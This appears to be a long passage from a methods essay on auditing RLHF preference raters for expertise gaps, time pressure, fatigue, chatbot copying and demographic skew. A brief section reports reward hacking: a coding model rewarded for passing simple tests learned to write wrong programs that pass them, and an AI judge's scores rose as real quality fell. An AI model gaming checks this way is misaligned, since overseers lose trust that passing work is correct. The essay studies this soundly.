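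Screening raters by country excludes qualified people along with spammers, which can make the pool worse. According to Landymore, some Scale memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

A skip option lets raters pass over answers they can't judge, and costs less than verifying everyone's qualifications. It works only if raters recognise what they don't know and don't lose pay by skipping. In the earlier example, a quarter of raters can check an answer and pick the right one 90% of the time, while the rest guess. The reward for sounding confident is 0.41 throughout.

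| Arrangement | Ratings from people who can check | Right answer chosen | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates | 25% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Skipping allowed, but half of those who can't check rate anyway | 40% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Routing by credentials, a fifth of which are false | 80% | 82% | 1.52 |
| Perfect routing or skipping | 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Even poor routing does much better here than a skip option that many people ignore. Skipping also slows the work, because if everyone who can't check an answer skips it, the developer has to offer each comparison to an average of four people to get one rating. A manager under pressure to finish might then remove the option.

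### Separating truth from style

A developer can also keep the same raters but ask them to judge each quality of an answer separately. The doctors in *Med-RewardBench* chose the better answer on each of six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. MultiPref's workers judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. The developer can then use specialists' judgements of truth and everyone's judgements of style.

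*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can learn separate expert judgements. The researchers trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. Training on all three together didn't reduce accuracy on any of them. On new comparisons in biology, the model matched the scientists' preferences 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Models for a single field did slightly better than a general one when that field had plenty of data.

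GlobalLogic's revised rule could work in a similar way. A contractor who knows nothing about cardiology can still judge whether an answer is well organised, and Google would know from the note about missing expertise to ignore that person's view of the medicine. But if Google combined the contractor's judgements into one rating and dropped the note, the contractor's opinion of the organisation would count as an opinion of the whole answer.

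Raters who can't check the facts may also give the polished answer a higher mark for truth, even when they score truth separately. The auditor can test for this by applying the crossed test to the truth scores alone. If polish still has a large weight, laypeople shouldn't be scoring truth.

### Criteria written by experts

An expert can also break a specialist question into simpler ones that laypeople can answer. A layperson may not know whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, but can check whether an answer warns about bleeding and advises the user to talk to a pharmacist. A pharmacist can write these checks into a rubric for laypeople to apply. Scale Labs used this approach in DistressBench, a test of how chatbots respond to people in distress. Licensed clinicians wrote 718 conversations and the scoring criteria for the test.

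An answer might still include both warnings and then recommend aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding. It would lose no marks if the rubric didn't mention aspirin. A model trained on the scores can learn to exploit such gaps. Scale Labs reports that the AI judge used in this kind of training may keep raising its scores while the true quality of the answers falls.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares scoring against written criteria with stating an overall preference. Its researchers had a language model write legal work at three intended levels of quality. They then had 51 lawyers give 1,539 scores using criteria written by experts, and 1,530 preferences between pairs. Because the researchers chose the quality levels in advance, they can see which method recovers the intended order more reliably. A developer could also have laypeople apply the criteria, to see how close they come to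 the specialists' accuracy.

### AI assistance

For some factual questions, AI may already be a better judge than a layperson. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models and automatic metrics often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality human ratings can improve them. If this is true for medical facts, a developer gains little by paying more laypeople to compare them.

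An AI judge matches specialists more closely in some subjects than in others. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked 16 models in several fields, once by specialists' preferences and once by an AI judge's. The rankings were nearly identical in finance, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53, which means the judge and the specialists put about 28 of the 120 possible pairs of models in opposite order, although they agreed on the top three. The researchers couldn't identify why the fields differed.

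AI judges have biases too, including some about wording. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and an AI judge marked written answers against a reference answer. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The experts had paid more attention to clinically important errors, while AI judges had relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference.

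AI judges can also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own between 0.32 and 2.94 places too high, depending on the model. The bias varied much less between specialties, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and those differences could have arisen by chance. A developer should therefore avoid using a model to judge its own answers, whatever the subject.

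AI can also help human raters instead of replacing them, for instance by pointing out possible errors, writing tests for a program or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues observe that few studies have tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors. The crossed test offers a way to do this. If an AI critic helps, raters should choose the plain correct answer more often, not just feel more confident.

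### Checkable answers

When a program checks a model's answers, a weak check can reward wrong ones. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Rewarding it only for passing the full set would have better matched what they wanted.

Developers can sometimes check answers even to questions that seem to need expert opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured skill in designing AI experiments by the results the experiments produced. The test had eight research tasks and 24 human experts, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard and needed less than half as much computing for experiments to reach the same results. TASTE instead measured agreement with researchers' preferences, and the best model scored only 60%.

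The two tests measure different skills, so the contrast doesn't show that the researchers in TASTE preferred the wrong proposals. TasteVal scores work on a fixed problem, whereas the researchers in TASTE judged which problem and plan were worth pursuing. Checking by experiment is also slow, since each attempt in TasteVal could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or run for up to 120 hours.

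## Testing whether workload changes the ratings

A pharmacist who knows that warfarin and ibuprofen don't mix can still pick the worse of two answers if she has only two minutes to read them and the bad advice comes in the last paragraph. A test of expertise that gives her plenty of time won't reveal this, so an auditor also needs to know whether raters choose differently when they are rushed, tired or upset.

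### What raters say about their work

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. In the survey, 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those workers, at least a third of the whole sample, felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described projects that allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired at the time limit and the worker earned nothing for it.

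The summary also states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but the detailed results are milder. The 87% appears to be everyone except the 13% who answered "never", and it includes 37% who said this happened at least once a month. Only 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages describe the respondents, not the industry. Many respondents also did other work, such as rating search results or moderating videos. Self-reports can show that workers felt rushed, but not whether haste changed which answer they picked.

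Press accounts describe similar pressure. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a Guardian investigation in which a rater described being pressed to work faster on medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google gave the same reply as in the GlobalLogic case. In October 2026 bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose client, a leading AI lab, had sharply cut the time for each task and stopped paying for tasks that ran over. That account comes from one anonymous worker and gives neither the old time limit nor the new one.

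### Shortcuts

Haste could lead to random or systematic mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, raters will save effort by answering at random. But hurried raters can also do so by picking the longer answer or the first one on the screen.

Suppose raters normally pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, regardless of which is longer, and that when rushed, they use a shortcut in 30% of comparisons. The last two columns give the weights a reward model would learn, calculated as in the test that crossed correctness with polish.

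| Shortcut | Better answer chosen when longer | Better answer chosen when shorter | Weight of quality | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 71% | 71% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pick the first answer, in random order | 71% | 71% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pick the longer answer | 86% | 56% | 1.03 | 0.79 |

Showing the answers in random order turns a habit of picking the first one into random error. It doesn't correct a habit of picking the longer answer. That habit trains the reward model to score longer answers higher, even though none of these raters favors length when reading carefully.

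Some raters may read the first answer, find it acceptable and stop. They would still reject a plainly bad first answer, so they would make most of their errors on pairs where both answers are acceptable. Those pairs include many of the value-laden ones, such as the two answers about stopping an antidepressant. These raters could look accurate on obvious test items while giving the developer little information about how to balance caution against helpfulness.

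Time pressure can also change the standard people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. If time pressure shifts raters' standards in the same direction, their ratings will share a bias.

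*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a rater's job. It varied how long participants had to work and when they could use a chatbot. Participants with enough time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. Time explained about 6% of the variation in overall evaluation scores that the other factors did not explain. But participants were not choosing between two chatbot answers, so the effect may be a different size in preference data.

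### Handing the task to a chatbot

A rater who is short of time can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A company spokeswoman said some had been caught doing so, but the article gives no number.

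Researchers have better figures for tasks that involve writing. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a chatbot to summarise a text when nobody had told them not to. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using a chatbot to answer open-ended questions.

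Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use at least once. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who used chatbots. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

These figures may overstate chatbot use in preference rating, where raters only have to click rather than write. They may understate it when the answers are long and specialized, because those take much more effort to read. Nobody seems to have measured chatbot use in preference rating and published the result. It is harder to detect there because the researchers in the survey relied heavily on clues such as an AI-like writing style, which a click can't provide.

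When several raters consult the same chatbot, they come to share its biases. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who saw a chatbot's suggestions while labelling topics in transcripts matched the chatbot 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 43.9% for annotators who worked without the suggestions.

The usual agreement check would miss raters who copy a chatbot. Suppose any two raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and 30% of them start copying one chatbot that agrees with human raters equally often. Two raters who copy it always agree with each other, so overall agreement rises to about 75%. To look for copying, an auditor can give the same comparisons to several popular chatbots and see whether any rater matches one of them far more often than other raters do. A close match is a reason to talk to the rater but not proof of copying, because a careful expert might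 also agree with a good chatbot.

### Fatigue in a small labelling project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh. The students also gave the same label to more tweets in a row, with the average run growing from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students.

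The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But some runs occur by chance, and a lopsided mix of labels makes them longer. If the labels have shares $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and arrive in random order, the average run is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.62 identical labels even if no student repeated labels out of habit. A batch with fewer positive tweets would have longer runs, however carefully the students worked. An auditor should therefore shuffle each rater's own labels within a batch and compare the actual runs with the shuffled ones. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance alone gives an average run of 2 choices in the same position.

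Neither labelling speed nor tweet length predicted agreement. The typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. The best predictor was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when they labelled it within a minute of each other and 65 when they labelled it more than a day apart.

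Abdulmumin and colleagues link the growing gaps to university deadlines, which spread the later batches over more days. Students who worked at the same time may also have talked to each other, since the software hid their labels from one another but couldn't keep them from talking. If they did, the early agreement was too high and fatigue explains less of the later decline. The study had three people and no random assignment, so it can't separate these explanations. It also collected sentiment labels, which differ from preferences.

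Some studies of fatigue have to assume how large its effect is. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated assigning tasks by mood and tiredness, with fatigue set to worsen performance by 2% or 4%. The simulated annotators made fewer errors when the system took their condition into account, but this doesn't show how much real raters would gain.

### Could distressed raters change a model's tone?

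Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained psychological strain can push many raters' preferences in the same direction. They call this a rater state shift. In their account, strained raters come to prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror their emotion and delay any practical suggestion. Training on those preferences would make a chatbot answer this way.

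The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference work itself, or raters might carry it over from other jobs, such as labelling violent material for the same vendor. If the prompts were the cause, ratings would drift within a session as upsetting prompts accumulated. Detecting strain from other jobs would require a record of each rater's previous work.

The researchers make five predictions:

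| Prediction | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| P1: Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content | Private records of each rater's work |
| P2: A model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions | The model's answers |
| P3: Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Answers from several models, and knowledge of their raters' conditions |
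| P4: On distress prompts, affected models offer far more validation than practical redirection | The same |
| P5: On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models favour support over stock refusals | The same |

Only P1 is directly about the ratings. The others are about finished models, where a validating tone could equally come from a company's deliberate choice, its system prompt or its other training data.

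Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot to test whether software can measure the style reliably. It would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. Where software classifies parts of an answer, its labels would have to match independent reference labels with a kappa above 0.6. The measures built on those labels would need an intraclass correlation above 0.7, and repeated samples would have to correlate above 0.7. The main result would count as positive only if the gap in style between distress and neutral prompts varied across the three versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

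Passing these thresholds would show that the measuring tool works, but not that the theory is true. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for this model's training, so a change in tone between versions couldn't be traced to tired or distressed human raters.

The framework is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since an exhausted rater might instead favour short answers that end an upsetting task sooner. A developer with the right records could test whether workload changes the ratings, and in which direction.

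### The test

The auditor should first randomise the order of tasks, so that the first and last hours of a shift contain about the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Each rater's early choices can then be compared with their late ones. If someone picks the longer answer 55% of the time in the first hour and 60% in the last, a stable preference for detail can't explain the change. Repeating some tasks early and late in a shift, without telling the raters, makes the comparison stricter.

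To isolate the effect of time pressure, the developer can run an experiment in which each rater works under a short time limit on some days and a long one on others, in random order. The developer should pay raters by the hour under both limits, or the experiment will mix the effect of time with the effect of losing money. The sample should include pairs of responses where the better one is already known, and in some of these pairs the better response should be the shorter one.

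Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that rater *i* picks the longer answer in comparison *j*. The auditor can then fit a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_1T_{ij} + b_2H_{ij} + b_3D_{ij} + b_4E_{ij} + b_5F_{ij} + b_6Q_j$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_i$ | Rater *i*'s usual lean towards longer answers |
| $T_{ij}$ | 1 under the short limit, 0 under the long one |
| $H_{ij}$ | Hours since the start of the shift |
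| $D_{ij}$ | Share of the rater's last 20 prompts with distressing content |
| $E_{ij}$ | Days of experience on the project |
| $F_{ij}$ | 1 if the longer answer appears first, otherwise 0 |
| $Q_j$ | 1 if specialists consider the longer answer better, −1 if worse, 0 if equal |

If $b_1$ is 0.20, the short limit raises a 55% chance of picking the longer answer to 60%. If $b_2$ is 0.05, four hours of work have the same effect. The auditor shouldn't add the time a rater spent on each comparison to the regression, because a short limit works mainly by reducing that time, and controlling for it would hide the effect. The same regression works for other outcomes, such as picking the first answer or the more cautious one.

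A rise from 55% to 60% sounds small. But if the two answers are equally good, it doubles the reward for length from 0.20 to 0.41. The number of independent ratings needed under each limit, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times0.45+0.60\times0.40)}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

Ratings from the same person aren't independent, so the test needs more of them. Suppose each rater works under only one time limit and supplies 50 ratings, and the correlation between a rater's choices is 0.05. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 5,280 ratings from 106 raters under each limit. Having every rater work under both limits avoids most of this increase, because a rater's usual preferences affect both sets of ratings equally. Some of the increase remains if raters react differently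 to time pressure.

If the limits are five and ten minutes per rating and raters use all the time, collecting 1,530 ratings under each limit takes about 380 hours in total. At $31 an hour, the average for AI trainers in the Mercor figures, that costs roughly $11,900 before fees.

### What can look like fatigue, or hide it

Raters learn as they work, which can cancel out the effect of tiredness on their accuracy. Tiredness should ease overnight, but skill should last. If accuracy falls during each day but starts higher each morning than the morning before, raters are probably both tiring and learning. The regression therefore includes hours into the shift and days on the project as separate terms.

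If tasks aren't randomly ordered, raters may take the easy ones first and leave the harder ones for later. Suppose raters are right on 90% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones, regardless of the time of day. If 80% of the morning's tasks are easy but only 40% of the afternoon's, accuracy falls from 85% to 75% without any effect from fatigue.

Tired raters may also go home early, which can hide some of the drop in accuracy. In a pool of 100 raters who start at 85% accuracy, half might remain at that level all day while the other half fall to 65% by the sixth hour. If everyone keeps working, average accuracy falls by ten points. If 40 of the tired raters leave before the sixth hour, the average among those still working falls by only about three. Comparing each rater's later ratings with their earlier ones doesn't solve this, because those who left have no sixth-hour ratings. The developer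 can assign shift lengths at random or look at how people's ratings changed just before they quit.

Skipping causes a similar problem. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. If careful raters skip long answers under a tight limit, the remaining ratings of those answers come from people willing to skim. The auditor should therefore treat skips as one of the experiment's outcomes instead of deleting them.

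Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. One rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the overall median was 5.2 minutes. To read both stories in that time, the rater would have had to read at least 500 words a minute, even without pausing to rate them. Yet the rater's pace was steady, and removing their ratings changed the results about as much as removing those of some much slower raters. These findings give no reason to single out the fast rater, though they don't prove that the rater read everything. A developer should judge fast raters by their accuracy on comparisons with known answers and their consistency on comparisons repeated without their knowledge.

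### Repairs and what they cost

If short limits distort the choices, the simplest repair is to give raters more time. At $31 an hour, 10,000 ratings cost about $25,800 at five minutes each and $41,300 at eight. If the longer limit removes the haste, it is cheaper than buying more rushed ratings. In the earlier example, haste lowers the share of raters who pick the better answer from 80% to 71%, so it takes about 2.6 times as many ratings, at a cost of about $68,000, to identify that answer with the same confidence. Extra ratings also won't correct the bias if rushed raters favour longer answers.

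Developers should also pay for time over the limit. Otherwise a rater loses money by reading a long answer to the end.

If choices drift late in the shift, the developer can shorten shifts or discard ratings from the affected hours. Discarding the last two hours of an eight-hour day raises the cost of each usable rating by a third, assuming a steady pace. It also wastes people's work, so shorter shifts are better if raters can afford them. Some may not be able to, since the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey was $15 an hour.

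The developer can limit how much distressing material each rater sees and provide support. Only 1% of respondents in the same survey had a timed cap on sensitive work, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. These measures are worth having for the raters' sake, even if their mood turns out not to affect the data. An experiment that deliberately upset people to test whether it does would need ethical review, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out.

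Simple measures can reduce chatbot use but won't end it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, asking workers not to use chatbots and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning may also give workers the idea of using a chatbot.

Discarding careless raters' work can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a project in which crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 people but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost less, at $68.75 per 100. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, but the student sample was too small to establish that they were more accurate.

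## Testing whether the make-up of the pool changes the ratings

Even raters who know the subject and have time to read can produce skewed ratings if most of them come from the same part of society. For example, opinions on how much a chatbot should tell a patient who wants to stop an antidepressant may vary with age, politics or religion. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a different pool would have judged the same answers differently.

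### Following group differences into trained models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how ratings differ between social groups and then trained models on each group's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person scored five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people judged each answer.

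All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a small chatbot without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

The researchers analysed the scores with a mixed ordinal regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of a higher rating, holding the other traits constant and accounting for each rater's own tendencies. Seven differences stood out, and the last column shows what each difference would mean if half of the comparison group agreed that an answer had the quality being rated.

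| Group, compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black raters, White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black raters, White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
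| Ages 51–60, ages 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in toxicity scores, and here it amounts to about five percentage points. The abstract also gives 27.9% as the figure for conservatives on emotional awareness, but the main text and regression tables give that figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%, so the error hardly matters.

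The regressions tested 70 differences, and chance alone would produce fewer than one, on average, with a p-value of 0.01 or less. All seven differences in the table have p-values that low, so most are probably real. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any quality.

In the second half of the study, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity (from 0 to 1) and emotional awareness (yes or no).

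In results pooled across the seven models, training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings. That gap means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Training on White raters' data produced emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters' data. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

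### How far to trust the result

Conservative and Black raters gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Generous marking alone can't explain this, because DPO trains a model on which of two answers a group rated higher. If a group marks every answer one step higher, those comparisons stay the same, except where scores hit the top of the scale. The groups may instead have disagreed about which answers were more emotionally aware.

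If so, the result depends on whose idea of emotional awareness GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might score lower because its responses are less considerate, or because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of liberals. Having both conservatives and liberals score both models would help separate these explanations.

The researchers checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Random mistakes would make the measured gaps too small. If the judge gave the wrong yes-or-no verdict on a random 15% of answers, a true gap of 0.07 would appear as 0.049. But mistakes that favour one group's style could produce a gap of that size even if there were no true gap.

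The seven models also learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model. The study's 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching White dataset was the same size. A different sample of White raters might have produced a noticeably different model. Training on two random samples from one group would show how large a gap chance can create, but Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

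The study covered a narrow topic, and the researchers chose a chatbot likely to give offensive answers. Groups may differ less over ordinary requests, or more over subjects the study left out, such as religion. The experiment makes it plausible that the make-up of a pool can shift a model's behaviour by a few points on a subject where people are likely to disagree.

### Does keeping disagreement help?

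Ali and colleagues also compared five aggregation rules, this time using everyone's toxicity ratings. The last column shows how much each trained model's toxicity score differs from the untrained model's.

| Rule | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
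| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote. However, the datasets differed in size. Keeping every rating gave the model three times as many labels as majority vote did, and the unanimous set was tiny because raters disagreed on roughly 85% of answers.

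Averaging removes the disagreement from the training labels but still uses every rating, and it did almost as well as keeping the ratings separate. Using only one person's rating, which discards about two-thirds of the data, did much worse. These results fit the simpler explanation that models learn more from more ratings.

Majority vote was also at a disadvantage because three raters using a five-point scale may all choose different scores, and the researchers broke such ties at random. If the scores are 1, 3 and 5, averaging gives 3, while majority vote could give any of the three. That may be why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. With 30 raters per answer, ties would be much rarer.

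A different benefit of keeping the spread of opinion may be a slightly better warning when a label is contested. Using the hate-speech data, Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the full split of votes. Both matched the dataset's label on about 58% of disputed posts, compared with 80% of posts on which raters agreed. But on posts that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the second classifier was less confident when it was wrong (65%, against 71% for the first).

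### What a rater's background predicts

You can't predict much about how a rater will judge a particular answer from the group they belong to. In Ali and colleagues' data, people in the same group disagreed a great deal about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters.

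In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual ratings from age, gender, race and education. They combined five datasets, totalling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, that covered judgements such as how polite an email is and whether a chatbot conversation is safe. When the test included raters the model had seen in training, demographic data improved its predictions, but a rater's ID number improved them much more. When all the raters in the test were new, demographic data hardly helped.

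The explanation seems to be that an unusual profile identifies an individual rater. If only one rater is a 62-year-old Asian man with a doctorate, the model can link that description to his particular rating habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits and was small or inconsistent for raters who shared a common profile.

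*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reports a more encouraging result, using ratings of how offensive comments were on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's average error fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when it was given a rater's background, and to 0.69 when it was also given the rater's answers to questions about life online. Rater ID numbers made the predictions worse, which suggests that the profiles do more than identify individuals. But the researchers suspect that their model couldn't make good use of numerical codes, and more than nine in ten of the profiles belonged to only one rater, so the model may still have used some profiles to identify individuals.

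How much raters' backgrounds affect their ratings also depends on what they are judging. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that sends each rating through different parts of its network according to the rater's background. It beat rival methods for every group on toxic comments. It did worse on the safety of chatbot conversations, the task closest to preference rating, where background had little influence on the ratings.

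Background data becomes more useful when the aim is to predict averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a judgement into three parts:

$$y = c + d + e$$

Here *c* is the general view of the item, *d* is how far people with the rater's background depart from it, and *e* is whatever is specific to the individual. Averaging many raters mostly cancels out *e*, as it would random error, but *d* remains as a shared bias. A group difference that can't be detected in one person's ratings can therefore be clear in the average of a hundred people's.

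In three datasets, no single rater trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Giving untrained language models information about raters' backgrounds barely changed how accurately they predicted individuals' judgements (from 58.7% to about 59%), but it cut the squared error of their predictions of the population average by about a third.

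Part of that gain had little to do with knowledge of particular groups. Without background data, the models predicted that nearly all raters would find a post inoffensive for 37% of items, when the true figure was 17%. Mentioning a rater's background lowered the predicted figure to about 26%, perhaps because it prompted the models to account for differences between people.

### Small differences and close verdicts

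Even a trait that explains very little of the variation can decide a close case. Suppose 80% of a pool belongs to group A, and 45% of group A call an answer harmful. The other 20% belong to group B, and 65% of them call it harmful. Group membership explains only 2.6% of the variation in these judgements:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2\times(0.65-0.45)^2}{0.49\times0.51}=0.026$$

Two members of group A agree 50.5% of the time, and a member of A agrees with a member of group B 48.5% of the time. The groups are hard to tell apart from individual ratings, even though most of A rates the answer acceptable and most of B rates it harmful.

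A small shift in ratings flips more majority verdicts when more items are close to an even split. Suppose a change in the pool raises the share of raters who call an item harmful by three percentage points on every item. The verdict flips on items that were between 47% and 50%. If the shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that is 3% of items. If they cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 12%. Value-laden questions are likely to include many close calls, so an auditor should look at them separately.

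### The test

People from every group should judge the same items, because otherwise a gap between the groups' average ratings may reflect the items. One of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used comes close to this, with 104 people judging nearly all of 350 chatbot conversations. Assigning items at random, as Ali and colleagues did, also prevents systematic differences between the groups' items, but it leaves more random error than having everyone judge the same ones.

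The auditor can then fit a model that separates the effects of rater, group and item. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that rater *i*, who belongs to group *k*, calls item *j* harmful:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + g_k + v_j + w_{jk}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The overall tendency to call items harmful |
| $a_i$ | How strict the rater is compared with others in the same group |
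| $g_k$ | How strict the group is on average |
| $v_j$ | How harmful the item seems to people in general |
| $w_{jk}$ | How far the group departs from its usual strictness on this item |

The last term often matters most. A group that is stricter about everything has a large $g_k$ but may still rank the answers as other groups do. A large $w_{jk}$ means the group objects to something specific, and this can change which answer wins a comparison.

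The rater term accounts for the correlation between one person's ratings. If 25 members of group B each judge 40 items and that correlation is 0.2, their 1,000 ratings give about as much information as 114 independent ones. The standard error of B's overall rate of 65% is then 4.5 points, instead of the 1.5 points it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

Estimates for single items are much less certain. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap like the one between A and B on one item, the auditor needs about 93 raters from each group. Few auditors can afford that many raters for hundreds of items, so they usually let the model pull uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose a group's judgements of single items typically depart from its usual lean by 5 points. If 25 raters' judgements of one item depart from that lean by 20 points on average, with a standard error of 10, the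 model estimates a true departure of only 4 points.

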